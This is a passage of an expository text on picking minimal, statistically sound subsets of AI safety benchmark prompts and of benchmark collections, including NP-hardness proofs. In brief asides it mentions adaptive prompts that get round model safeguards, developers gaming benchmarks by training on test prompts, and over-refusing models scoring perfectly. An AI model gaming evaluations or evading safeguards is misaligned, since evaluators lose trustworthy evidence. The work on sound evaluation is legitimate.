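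Quotas don't make the problem harder. If the suite must have 50 prompts on weapons, 20 on privacy and 10 on defamation, the smallest suite has 80 prompts, and again any 80 with the right number in each category will do. Such a suite exists whenever each category has at least as many prompts as its quota, which a program can check by counting.

With AIR-Bench, the tester also has to choose which level of the tree to cover. A prompt for one of the 314 specific categories also covers the broader categories above it, so 314 prompts cover all four levels. Covering only the 45 third-level categories takes 45 prompts, but the shorter suite can miss large differences within a category. Hate speech is a single third-level category, and the 22 models tested by Zeng and colleagues refused it more consistently than any other. Yet many of them often wrote hate speech about people's occupations while refusing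 to write it about their age. A tester with one hate-speech prompt would see only one of these behaviours.

AILuminate prompts are also labeled by the type of user who might write them. A "naive" user asks for something harmful directly, and a "knowledgeable" user adds a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Twelve prompts, one per category, can include both types of user. Covering every combination of category and user type takes 24 prompts, and choosing them still requires no search because each prompt belongs to exactly one combination.

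The single label describes the prompt, though, and a model's response may not match it. A prompt about defamation could lead a model to help with fraud, and a response that endorses violence against an ethnic group is both hateful and an encouragement to violent crime. AILuminate records any violation under the prompt's category. MLCommons is considering labelling the response instead, which would make the hazard grades more accurate. But then nobody could choose a covering suite in advance, because the hazards a prompt brings out would differ between models and testers would learn them only by running the prompt.

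### When prompts have several labels

If designers labelled each prompt with every hazard it involves, fewer than 12 prompts might cover all 12 categories. Finding the smallest such set would be an easy instance of the set cover problem. With only 12 categories, the table method from the section on software test suites finds the exact minimum in seconds.

The same method is useless for 314 categories, because its table needs an entry for every subset of them, about 3 × 10⁹⁴ in all. A version of AIR-Bench with overlapping labels might still be easy to minimise. It would be about the same size as the test pool for the program replace, which has 5,542 tests and 208 items, and Hsu and Orso's fastest solver handled that in seconds. A tester could reasonably try an integer program first, though with hundreds of categories it is no longer guaranteed to finish quickly.

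### Why one prompt per category is not enough

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to 10% of the prompts in every category. It has a 28% chance of passing a test with one random prompt from each of 12 categories, since 0.9¹² is about 0.28. The tester needs more prompts to rule out such a model.

The number needed depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to establish. Let p be the share of prompts in a category on which the model fails. If the tester draws n prompts at random, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% or more, this chance is at most 0.99ⁿ. It drops below 5% when

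n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so 299 prompts are enough. If the model passes all 299, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in that category is below 1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is: a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular model is safe, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

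| Prompts passed without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p prompts, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Halving p doubles the number of prompts.

With a quota of 299 prompts per category, AILuminate's 12 categories need 3,588 prompts and AIR-Bench's 314 need 93,886. AILuminate's official test easily meets the quota, with 1,000 prompts per category, but AIR-Bench would have to be more than 16 times its present size. Its 18 or so prompts per category are enough to expose large weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues found that even the best models in 2024 refused only 89% of the prompts on average. But a model that passed every prompt in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 15% there.

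A suite can be much smaller if the tester only cares about the average over all categories. A random sample of 299 prompts from all of AILuminate is enough to show that the overall failure rate is below 1%. However, a model that failed on 6% of weapons prompts and no others would have an overall failure rate of just 0.5%. Separate quotas for each category protect against overlooking such a failure, and they account for nearly all of the suite's extra size.

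The same problem affects AILuminate's top grade, which requires harmful responses to no more than about 0.1% of prompts. In an official test of 12,000 prompts, that allows 12 failures. All 12 could fall in one category of 1,000 prompts, giving it a failure rate of 1.2%. MLCommons therefore publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall one. A model whose true overall rate is slightly above 0.1% could also easily have only 12 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a model could have at most six.

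When a tester checks many categories, some may look safe by luck. If the model passes every prompt in every category, the tester can still claim with 95% confidence that all 314 failure rates are below 1%, because the chance of a perfect result would be at most 5% if even one were 1% or higher. But if the model fails in some categories, the tester can't declare the others safe with the same confidence. A model with a 1% failure rate in all 314 categories would pass every prompt in about 16 of them by chance. To be 95% confident of not declaring any such category safe, the tester would need 871 prompts in each, or about 273,000 in total.

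### What the calculation assumes

The calculation applies only to the pool of prompts from which the tester draws at random. AILuminate's two prompt sets were drawn at random from one pool, but three suppliers wrote the prompts in that pool for the benchmark. A perfect score therefore supports a claim only about prompts like the suppliers', and real users may write quite different ones.

The draws must also be independent, which is doubtful for AIR-Bench. Zeng and colleagues expanded each original prompt by rewording it in an uncommon dialect and by adding an appeal to authority. If every original has both variants, the 5,694 prompts come from only 1,898 originals, or about six per category. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. In the extreme case, where the three versions always get the same result, 18 passes provide no more evidence than six, and show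 only that the failure rate is below 39%, instead of 15%.

Grading errors also matter. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful responses, the tester needs 373 prompts per category instead of 299. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, even a perfectly safe model has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a recorded failure. AILuminate grades responses with several language models and tunes them to miss as few harmful responses as possible, which leads to many false alarms. A tester using such a grader can't require a perfect score unless people check the flagged responses.

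The quota rises with the number of failures the tester decides beforehand to accept, from 299 prompts for none to 473 for one. Deciding to accept a failure after seeing it would give the model a second chance to pass and weaken the guarantee.

None of this protects against someone who searches for prompts that make a model fail. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a tool that adapts its prompts to the model under test, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. A model that fails on only 1% of random prompts may still be unsafe if attackers can find those prompts.

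Developers can also spoil the sample by training on the test prompts or by adjusting a model until it passes. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), McGregor, Lu and colleagues studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. One is that developers can run it as often as they like. McGregor, Lu and colleagues credit AILuminate with reducing this risk by restricting when developers can take the official test. MLCommons also keeps the official prompts secret.

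### Quotas when labels overlap

A prompt labelled both "hate" and "violent crimes" would count towards both quotas, so overlapping labels could make the suite smaller than the sum of the quotas. Choosing the fewest prompts that meet every quota is called the multicover problem. Its integer program is the same as the one for set cover, except that each category must have at least its quota of chosen prompts instead of at least 1.

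Suppose there are three categories, A, B and C, each with a quota of 299 prompts, and every prompt has two of the three labels. If each prompt counted toward only one category, the suite would need 897 prompts. Because each counts toward two, the suite needs at least half that many, which rounds up to 449. A suite of 449 can meet the quotas with 150 prompts labelled A and B, 149 labelled A and C, and 150 labelled B and C.

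Multicover is NP-hard in general, because set cover is the special case in which every quota is 1. The table method is no longer practical even for 12 categories. The table would need one entry for every combination of prompt counts, with each category's count ranging from 0 to 299, which gives 300¹², or about 5 × 10²⁹, entries.

But large quotas also make it easier to get very close to the minimum. As with set cover, the problem becomes easy if the solver may include fractions of prompts. It can then always find a best solution with no more partial prompts than there are categories. Including those prompts in full meets every quota and adds fewer prompts than there are categories, so with 12 categories, the suite has at most 11 more prompts than the minimum. That guarantee is useless when every quota is 1, because the minimum is then at most 12 anyway. When every quota is 299, the minimum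 is at least 299, so the suite is less than 4% too large.

This also works for hundreds of categories. With 314 categories and a quota of 299 prompts for each, the suite has at most 313 more prompts than the minimum. If no prompt has more than three labels, the minimum is at least 31,296, so the excess is at most about 1%. The exact minimum may be hard to find, but a 1% excess matters little to anyone already running 31,000 prompts.

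A more serious objection is that a minimised suite isn't a random sample. The solver tends to select prompts with many labels, and a request that combines hate, violence and weapons may be easier for a model to recognise as harmful than a request that involves only one. A model could then pass every prompt in the suite and still fail on more than 1% of ordinary prompts in each category. The calculation behind the quota of 299 assumed random draws, so meeting the quota with prompts chosen for their labels doesn't support the same conclusion.

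A tester can keep the guarantee by drawing prompts at random from the whole pool until every category has reached its quota. Within each category, the prompts drawn are still a random sample, and overlaps still count towards several quotas at once. The suite will usually be larger than the minimum, especially if some categories are rare. (Shrinking AIR-Bench with a statistical model of how hard each prompt is, which a later section covers, has a different aim.)

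### Categories with no questions

The calculations so far assume that every category has enough prompts to choose from. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and an accompanying Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether well-known public benchmarks cover the properties that the Code tells developers to consider. The paper lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine propensities, or things it tends to do, such as making up facts.

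Prandi and colleagues read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks they use. They left out tests of pure coding or mathematics and chose five of the rest: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions), BBQ (social bias) and TruthfulQA (common falsehoods). They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks have 194,955 questions in total.

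A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with all the capabilities and propensities it tests. Prandi and colleagues chose it by having experts label 597 questions by hand and comparing three models' labels with theirs. Gemini agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

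On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested for a lack of reliability. One question can have both labels, so these shares can't be added together, and the shares for all 22 categories total about 136%. Each benchmark has equal weight in the average, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700.

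| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
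| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Five of the 22 categories have no questions, so no selection algorithm can cover them. In the integer program, the constraint for an empty category requires a sum with no terms to be at least 1, so a solver would immediately report that no solution exists. Someone has to write new tests, find another benchmark that has them, or state that the suite omits these categories.

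The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mention that companies also use specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo, often confidentially, and they don't claim that nobody tests for the missing capabilities. A single suitable benchmark would fill an empty category. The mapping dates from August 2025, so anyone relying on it needs to add newer benchmarks first.

Adding a benchmark on the right topic may not be enough, though. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts about weapons of mass destruction and other indiscriminate weapons, far more than the 17 questions in the table, but they test whether a chatbot refuses to help. The Code's category concerns what the model knows and can work out, and a model that refuses every request can still have that knowledge.

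Several other categories have some questions, but too few. Only nine of the 22 have the 299 questions that the earlier calculation requires. A developer could run all 194,955 questions and still have too little evidence about the other 13.

If one question per category is enough, the 17 categories that aren't empty are easy to cover with three of the six benchmarks. TruthfulQA is necessary because it alone has questions about a model's reasoning about itself, and Humanity's Last Exam because it alone has questions about seeking power. Neither has questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a third benchmark is needed. Either CommonsenseQA or MMLU covers everything that remains. Choosing CommonsenseQA reduces the total to 14,252 questions, about 7% of the original number.

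That suite depends on two labels being right, because CommonsenseQA has just one question labelled as testing knowledge of such weapons and one labelled as testing autonomy. If either label is wrong, the suite fails to cover the list, and the solver's output would not show the error. When Prandi and colleagues checked Gemini's capability labels against the experts, about a fifth were wrong. MMLU is the safer choice because it has 16 questions on the first category and four on the second, though it makes the suite much longer.

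### How broader categories hide the gaps

A tester can also make an empty category disappear by merging it with others. The Code of Practice names four broad systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It doesn't state which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues worked out their own mapping. In that mapping, all four risks have some questions, including 844 for loss of control. An adequate suite therefore exists for the four risks but not for the 22 categories.

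A suite of two questions, one about misalignment and one about lawlessness, could cover all four risks in the mapping. Questions about misalignment, meaning a conflict with human intentions or values, count towards both harmful manipulation and loss of control. Questions about lawlessness count towards both cyberattacks and weapons. Nearly all of the 844 questions for loss of control are about misalignment, and according to Prandi and colleagues, most of those come from MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories. Good answers to them would not show whether a model is trustworthy.

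Merging can also inflate the totals. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they got this figure by adding the counts for its five components. A question with two of those labels counts twice, so the true share may be lower. The gap between this share and the 0.4% for loss of control is too wide for double counting to explain.

Zeng and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared three older safety benchmarks with the 45 third-level categories of their own list. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. At least eight categories were missing from all three, including automated decision-making and discouraging people from taking part in democracy, so even a suite that pooled every prompt from the three would not cover all 45.

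A benchmark's designers can themselves leave gaps in its coverage. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes an early version of what became AILuminate, which had 13 hazard categories but tests for only seven. Publishing the six untested categories let readers see what was missing. If MLCommons had listed only the seven tested categories, it could have claimed full coverage.

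### What a category label does not guarantee

Even when every category has plenty of prompts, they may test less than the category's label suggests. In the Code of Practice mapping, 9,502 questions have the label for processing several kinds of media, such as images and sound, but most of them are MMLU questions that only describe something visual in words. MMLU also accounts for most of the questions on hallucination, because any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. That treats a model that doesn't know a date the same as one that invents a source.

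In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed set of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and just two look for failures nobody had foreseen. Covering every hazard on a list therefore reveals little about harms its designers didn't think of. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

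A model could also pass these benchmarks without being useful. AIR-Bench's main score is the share of prompts that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. MLCommons acknowledges that a useless system could do well on AILuminate in the same way, although it expects such systems to be rare. A suite meant to establish that a model is both safe and useful also needs harmless requests, which fall outside all the hazard categories.

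Equal quotas also treat every category as equally common and equally harmful. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often real users make requests of that kind. They illustrate this by combining Claude 3 Haiku's results on AIR-Bench with request frequencies from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of prompts about hate. Requests involving hate were also almost three times as common, so the estimated failure rates were about 11 per million conversations for self-harm and 69 per million for hate.

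These figures hold only if the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which is uncertain. Still, the method gives a tester a reason to choose unequal quotas. Suppose the tester wants to show that each kind of failure happens in fewer than one in 100,000 requests. Self-harm makes up 0.05% of requests in Yu and colleagues' example, so its failure rate must be below 2%, which 149 prompts without a failure would show. Hate makes up 0.14%, so its failure rate must be below about 0.7%, which would take 418 such prompts.

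Setting prompt quotas by frequency alone would work poorly, because rare disasters would get almost no prompts. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be extremely uncommon, but a single harmful answer could matter more than thousands of insults. To set quotas by expected harm, a tester would also need to know how bad each kind of failure is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where one degree ends and the next begins.

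## Choosing a few benchmarks to represent a large collection

An evaluator can also build a suite from whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. Some collections of benchmarks are so expensive to run that their designers offer a "Lite" version. A Lite version usually aims to represent the full collection, which is a vaguer goal than covering a list of categories. How hard it is to find the smallest Lite version depends on what "represent" means.

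BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, in areas such as logical reasoning and translation. BIG-bench Lite is a subset of 24 of these tasks and is meant to provide "a canonical measure of model performance" using far fewer resources than the full collection. All 24 are stored as plain data files, so they are easier to run than tasks that need their own program.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The original version, now called HELM Classic, measured accuracy, fairness, robustness and several other properties across many scenarios, as HELM calls its benchmarks. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) call this version "quite heavyweight" and explain what they cut. They stopped altering questions to test robustness and fairness because those scores had closely followed accuracy.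 They dropped measures that need a model's probabilities, which are unavailable for many newer models. They also dropped the information-retrieval test, and with it that whole category, only because it was very expensive to run.

Seven of HELM Lite's ten scenarios come from HELM Classic, and the other three add medicine, law and translation. Liang and colleagues chose all ten by judgment, without an algorithm. The group also chose later sets by hand, such as the seven benchmarks in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

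### Positional representation

*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives two exact definitions of a representative subset of benchmarks. Both draw on voting theory and treat each benchmark's ranking of the models as a ballot. The first, positional representation, requires that a model that does well on many benchmarks in the full collection also does well on some in the subset.

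Suppose an evaluator has 100 benchmarks and sets a "group size" of 10. The subset must then include at least one benchmark for every full group of 10 on which a model ranks at or above a given cutoff. If a model comes first on 23 of the 100, the subset must include at least two of those 23. If it is in the top two on 76, the subset must include at least seven of those 76. The same rule applies to every model and every cutoff.

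In symbols, let N be the full collection, K the subset and g the group size. C(N, r, a) is the number of benchmarks in N on which model a is in the top r, and C(K, r, a) is the same count for K. The subset satisfies positional representation if, for every a and r,

C(K, r, a) ≥ ⌊C(N, r, a)/g⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With g = 1, the subset must be the whole collection. When g equals the number of benchmarks, any single benchmark will do.

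If there are n benchmarks and m models, the subset needs at least ⌊n/g⌋ benchmarks, because every model is in the top m on all n. Sometimes it needs more. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with four benchmarks, six models (u to z) and a group size of 2:

| Place | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | w | w |
| 2 | y | z | y | z |
| 3 | u | v | v | u |
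| 4 | z | y | z | y |
| 5 | v | u | u | v |
| 6 | w | w | x | x |

Model x comes first on benchmarks 1 and 2, so the subset must include at least one of them. Model y is in the top two only on benchmarks 1 and 3, so the subset must also include at least one of those. The six models together give one such requirement for each of the six pairs of benchmarks. A subset of two would leave out the other two benchmarks and fail the requirement for that pair, so the minimum is three, which is more than ⌊4/2⌋ = 2.

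The worst cases extend this idea by giving every group of g benchmarks a model that does well early in the ranking only on that group. A subset that leaves out g benchmarks then fails one of the models, so a successful subset needs at least n − g + 1 benchmarks. With six benchmarks and g = 2, the construction uses 30 models and raises the minimum from three to five. With 30 benchmarks and g = 10, the minimum rises from three to 21, but the construction uses about 60 million models, far more than any real leaderboard has.

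### A greedy algorithm with a fixed ceiling

Procaccia and colleagues' fast method turns the problem into set cover. It goes through the benchmarks' rankings from first place down and counts how often each model appears. Each time a model has g new appearances, the method groups the g benchmarks where they occurred into a bundle. The greedy algorithm then picks benchmarks until it has at least one from each bundle.

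This guarantees positional representation. For example, a model in the top r on 3g benchmarks has three complete bundles by place r. The model appears only once on each benchmark, so its bundles share no benchmarks, and a subset that reaches all three must include three different benchmarks.

The algorithm can require more than the definition does. Suppose a model comes first on four benchmarks, g is 2, and the bundles are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Benchmarks 1 and 2 would satisfy the definition, but the algorithm requires one from each bundle. Its subset may therefore be larger than necessary, even if it covers the bundles with as few benchmarks as possible.

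Each bundle contains g of the n benchmarks. If Q bundles are still unrepresented, some benchmark must belong to at least Q·g/n of them, so each pick removes at least a fraction g/n of those that remain. There are at most mn/g bundles at the start. After about (n/g) ln m picks, at most n/g remain, and every further pick removes at least one. The whole subset therefore has at most about

(n/g)(1 + ln m)

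benchmarks. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method could promise much less, because their worst cases need nearly this many, up to a smaller logarithmic factor.

This guarantee differs from the greedy algorithm's usual one, which only compares the size of its suite with the minimum. In ordinary set cover, the minimum can be the entire pool, for example if each test covers an item that no other test covers. That can't happen here when g is large, because every bundle has g benchmarks to choose from.

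But the upper limit on the subset's size is often too high to be useful. The paper's BIG-bench experiment has 141 tasks and 120 models. With a group size of 6, the formula guarantees a subset of at most 136 tasks, only five fewer than the full collection.

### Positional proportionality

A subset that satisfies positional representation can still make a model look better than it does on the full collection. A model that is in the top ten on exactly g benchmarks in the full collection must be in the top ten on at least one benchmark in the subset, but it could be in the top ten on every benchmark in the subset.

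Positional proportionality, the paper's second definition, limits errors in both directions. For every model and every cutoff, the share of benchmarks on which the model is in the top r must be almost the same in the subset as in the full collection:

|C(N, r, a)/|N| − C(K, r, a)/|K|| ≤ ε,

where |N| and |K| are the numbers of benchmarks in the collection and the subset. If a model comes first on 20 of 100 benchmarks and ε is 1/25, it must come first on between 16% and 24% of the subset.

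Neither definition implies the other. If all the benchmarks rank the models identically, any one of them satisfies positional proportionality exactly. But positional representation still requires at least two benchmarks when g is at most half the size of the collection, because it counts benchmarks instead of comparing shares.

Proportionality also preserves average scores under any rule that awards points by rank. If first place earns 1 point, last place earns 0 and no place earns more than the one above it, every model's average score in the subset is within ε of its average in the full collection. HELM Lite's main score, the mean win rate, follows such a rule when there are no ties. It is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios, so each drop of one place in a scenario lowers the score by the same amount.

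A subset can keep every model's mean win rate within ε of its value on the full collection and still rank the models differently. With ε = 0.1, a model with a mean win rate of 0.70 on the full collection could fall to 0.60 on the subset, while one with 0.55 could rise to 0.65 and overtake it. Two models are certain to keep their order only if their mean win rates on the full collection differ by more than 2ε.

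Random selection is enough to prove that a proportional subset exists. If an evaluator draws ln(2m)/ε² benchmarks at random, the chance that a given model's share at a given cutoff is off by more than ε is at most 1/(2m²). There are m² combinations of model and cutoff, so at least half of such draws satisfy every requirement. As in an opinion poll, the number of benchmarks needed doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Procaccia and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this number can't be reduced by more than a constant factor, although the constant in their proof is large.

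Real collections are too small for this bound to help much. With 120 models and ε = 0.1, the bound is 549 benchmarks, nearly four times as many as the BIG-bench experiment has. For HELM's 34 scenarios and 67 models, the bound is smaller than the collection only if the evaluator accepts errors above 0.38. A much smaller proportional subset may well exist, but the evaluator would have to search for it.

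### Representing any groups of benchmarks

An evaluator may care about more than rankings, so Procaccia and colleagues extend both definitions to any list of groups of benchmarks. The groups could be benchmarks in the same language, benchmarks of the same difficulty, or the benchmarks that each of ten experts considers important.

Generalized representation requires the subset to include at least ⌊|G|/g⌋ benchmarks from every group G, where |G| is the group's size. Generalized proportionality requires each group's share of the subset to be within ε of its share of the collection. The positional definitions are special cases with one group for each model and cutoff r, containing the benchmarks on which that model ranks in the top r.

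This resembles the multicover problem of the previous section, except that each group's quota depends on its size. A group with fewer than g benchmarks has a quota of zero, so a subset can satisfy generalized representation while leaving out whole categories. If g is 10 and the collection has only nine benchmarks on cyberattacks, the subset may include none of them.

An evaluator who wants every category covered can also require at least one benchmark from each. Under generalized representation, the evaluator can always meet this requirement by adding at most one benchmark per missing category, because extra benchmarks never violate the rule. They can, however, violate proportionality, which limits how large each group's share may be.

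An adequate subset always exists under both of the original definitions, because the full collection satisfies them. The only difficulty is finding the smallest one.

### The reduction from set cover

The quotas depend on group sizes, so the known hardness of multicover doesn't by itself prove that this problem is hard. Procaccia and colleagues prove separately, by a reduction from set cover, that finding the smallest subset is NP-hard for generalized representation.

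The reduction from set cover turns each set into a benchmark and each element into a group, which contains the benchmarks whose sets include that element. These groups may differ in size and therefore in quota, but set cover needs a quota of 1 for every element. The proof therefore adds new benchmarks to the smaller groups until every group has size g, the size of the largest group. Each new benchmark belongs to only one group.

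For example, take four elements and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. The largest group has two benchmarks, so g = 2, and two groups need padding:

| Group | Original benchmarks | Padding | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | A | X | 1 |
| Element 2 | A, B | None | 1 |
| Element 3 | B, C | None | 1 |
| Element 4 | C | Y | 1 |

The smallest set cover, {A, C}, also meets every quota here. Padding can't make a smaller subset possible, because an original benchmark from the same group can replace any padding benchmark in the subset. In the subset {X, B, Y}, for example, A can replace X and C can replace Y. These replacements never increase the number of benchmarks or leave a group out, so the smallest subset that meets every quota is the same size as the smallest set cover.

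The sizes match exactly, so the limit on approximation from the section on software test suites also applies here, with the number of groups in place of the number of items.

For generalized proportionality, the proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, the NP-hard problem illustrated earlier by covering 30 items with ten tests that exercise three items each. Each item becomes a group, and each test becomes a benchmark that belongs to three groups. The proof adds padding benchmarks that each belong to at most two groups, including some that belong to none, until every group makes up exactly 2/30 of the collection. With ε set to 1/30, the problem is to decide whether any subset of at most ten benchmarks is proportional.

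Every group's share of the subset must be at least 1/30, so the subset must include at least one benchmark from each of the 30 groups. Ten benchmarks can cover all 30 groups only if each belongs to three groups and no two share a group, so they form an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover contains exactly one benchmark from each group, so each group's share is 1/10, or 3/30. That differs from 2/30 by exactly ε, so the subset is proportional.

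### Rankings alone are enough to make it hard

Both proofs concern the general definitions, where the groups can be anything, but the paper's summary table also lists NP-hardness beside the positional definitions. These are special cases, and hardness doesn't automatically carry over from a general problem to a special case, as ordinary covering arrays illustrate. Groups that come from rankings have a lot of structure. For instance, the benchmarks on which a model ranks in the top three always include those on which it ranks in the top two.

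The table's entries are still correct, and a short argument from vertex cover proves them. The argument starts with a network that has an even number n of points and in which any vertex cover needs more than half of them. Vertex cover is still NP-hard for such networks, because any network can be turned into one by adding an unlinked point if necessary and then enough separate clusters of four mutually linked points. Each cluster adds exactly three to the size of the smallest cover.

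Each point becomes a benchmark, and each link gets two models. The top half of every ranking has one place per link. The link's first model takes that place on the two benchmarks at the link's ends, and its second model takes it on all the others. The bottom half lists the other model from each link, in the same order of links.

With a group size of 2, the subset must be a vertex cover, meaning that it includes at least one end of every link, because the first model for each link does well only on that link's two benchmarks. To meet the remaining requirements, the subset needs at most n/2 benchmarks in total, or n/2 − 1 that aren't at the ends of a particular link. Any vertex cover with more than n/2 benchmarks meets these requirements, so the smallest subset is a smallest vertex cover. The four-benchmark table above works in much the same way, with a link between every pair of benchmarks.

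Positional proportionality is also hard, and the proof uses the same rankings with ε set just below 2/n. Leaving out both ends of a link then gives an error of 2/n, slightly above ε, while any vertex cover with more than n/2 points keeps every error within ε.

### How much overlap the hardness needs

When no benchmark belongs to more than one group, generalized representation is as easy as meeting quotas for prompts with a single label. If a collection has 60 benchmarks in English, 25 in Chinese and 15 in Spanish, a group size of 10 gives quotas of six, two and one. Any nine benchmarks that meet these quotas form a smallest subset.

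Proportionality is easy for separate groups too. For a given subset size, the rule sets a minimum and maximum number of benchmarks for each group. A program checks whether some choice of numbers within those ranges adds up to that size, and repeats the check for every possible size.

Adding difficulty levels makes each benchmark count towards two groups, its language and its difficulty. The smallest representative subset is still easy to find, because the matching methods for tests that exercise at most two items extend to quotas. With a third classification, such as subject, the problem can become NP-hard. Exact cover by 3-sets is NP-hard even when every set contains one item from each of three separate lists, and the padding argument above reduces that version to choosing a representative subset.

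Real collections can have more overlap than that. In Google's list of BIG-bench tasks, one task measures how well a model can persuade another copy of itself that a statement is true. It has seven keywords, including alignment, game play and truthfulness. Positional groups also overlap heavily, because each benchmark ranks every model and so belongs to at least one group for each model.

### BIG-bench and HELM as test cases

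Procaccia and colleagues compared their methods with three subsets already in use. The third comes from Cal Hospital Compare, which uses 12 measures to identify California hospitals with good safety records. The last column of the table gives the smallest group size that any subset as large as the existing one could satisfy, which follows from the minimum of ⌊n/g⌋.

| Collection | Benchmarks or measures | Models or hospitals ranked | Size of existing subset | Smallest possible group size |
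|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 120 | 24 | 6 |
| HELM | 34 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Hospital safety | 50 | 282 | 12 | 4 |

The 141 BIG-bench tasks are those that use plain data files and have results for every model. Procaccia and colleagues counted a model separately when its prompt contained zero, one, two or three worked examples, so the 120 "models" include several versions of each model. For HELM, they used only accuracy scores.

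The exact minimums come from an integer program with one constraint for each model and cutoff. For BIG-bench, the program has 141 variables and 14,400 constraints. The program for proportionality has two constraints per model and cutoff, one for each direction of error. It also needs a constraint that the subset can't be empty, because an empty subset satisfies all the others.

The greedy algorithm did much better than its theoretical upper bound in all three cases. The integer program found noticeably smaller subsets than the greedy algorithm for small group sizes, where the subset has to preserve the rankings in more detail, but exact optimisation helped less for larger group sizes.

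In each case, the greedy algorithm also found a subset smaller than the existing one that satisfied positional representation for a smaller group size. For positional proportionality, the integer program likewise found smaller subsets with smaller errors. An evaluator who wants to preserve these rankings could therefore run fewer benchmarks than BIG-bench Lite contains and represent the collection better by this measure.

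Procaccia and colleagues ran the solver, CPLEX, on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The solver reached the limit only on BIG-bench, so some of the BIG-bench subsets it found may be larger than necessary. HELM's 34 scenarios have about 17 billion possible subsets, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The solver found useful subsets of both collections even though the problem is NP-hard.

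The comparison is a little unfair to the existing subsets, because the new ones were optimised for the properties used to judge them. Liang and colleagues had other aims for HELM Lite, such as adding medicine and law, and never described it as a representative sample of HELM Classic. Procaccia and colleagues say they assume, only for illustration, that it was meant to be one. The comparison uses the seven scenarios that appear in both versions.

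An evaluator with good reasons for an existing subset can keep it and add to it. Procaccia and colleagues used the integer program to find the fewest additions that would make each subset representative. Keeping the existing subset fixes some of the program's variables, which also leaves the solver with less to search. For small group sizes, the extended subsets were sometimes smaller than those the greedy algorithm built from scratch. Adding fewer than five hospital measures greatly reduced the error in proportionality.

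### New models and unbalanced collections

The guarantees apply only to the models whose results the evaluator used to choose the subset, so they don't limit the error for models released later. Procaccia and colleagues expect their subsets to remain reasonable in the short term, and they recommend choosing them again when new benchmarks appear or models change substantially. They leave open whether anyone can prove a guarantee for new models.

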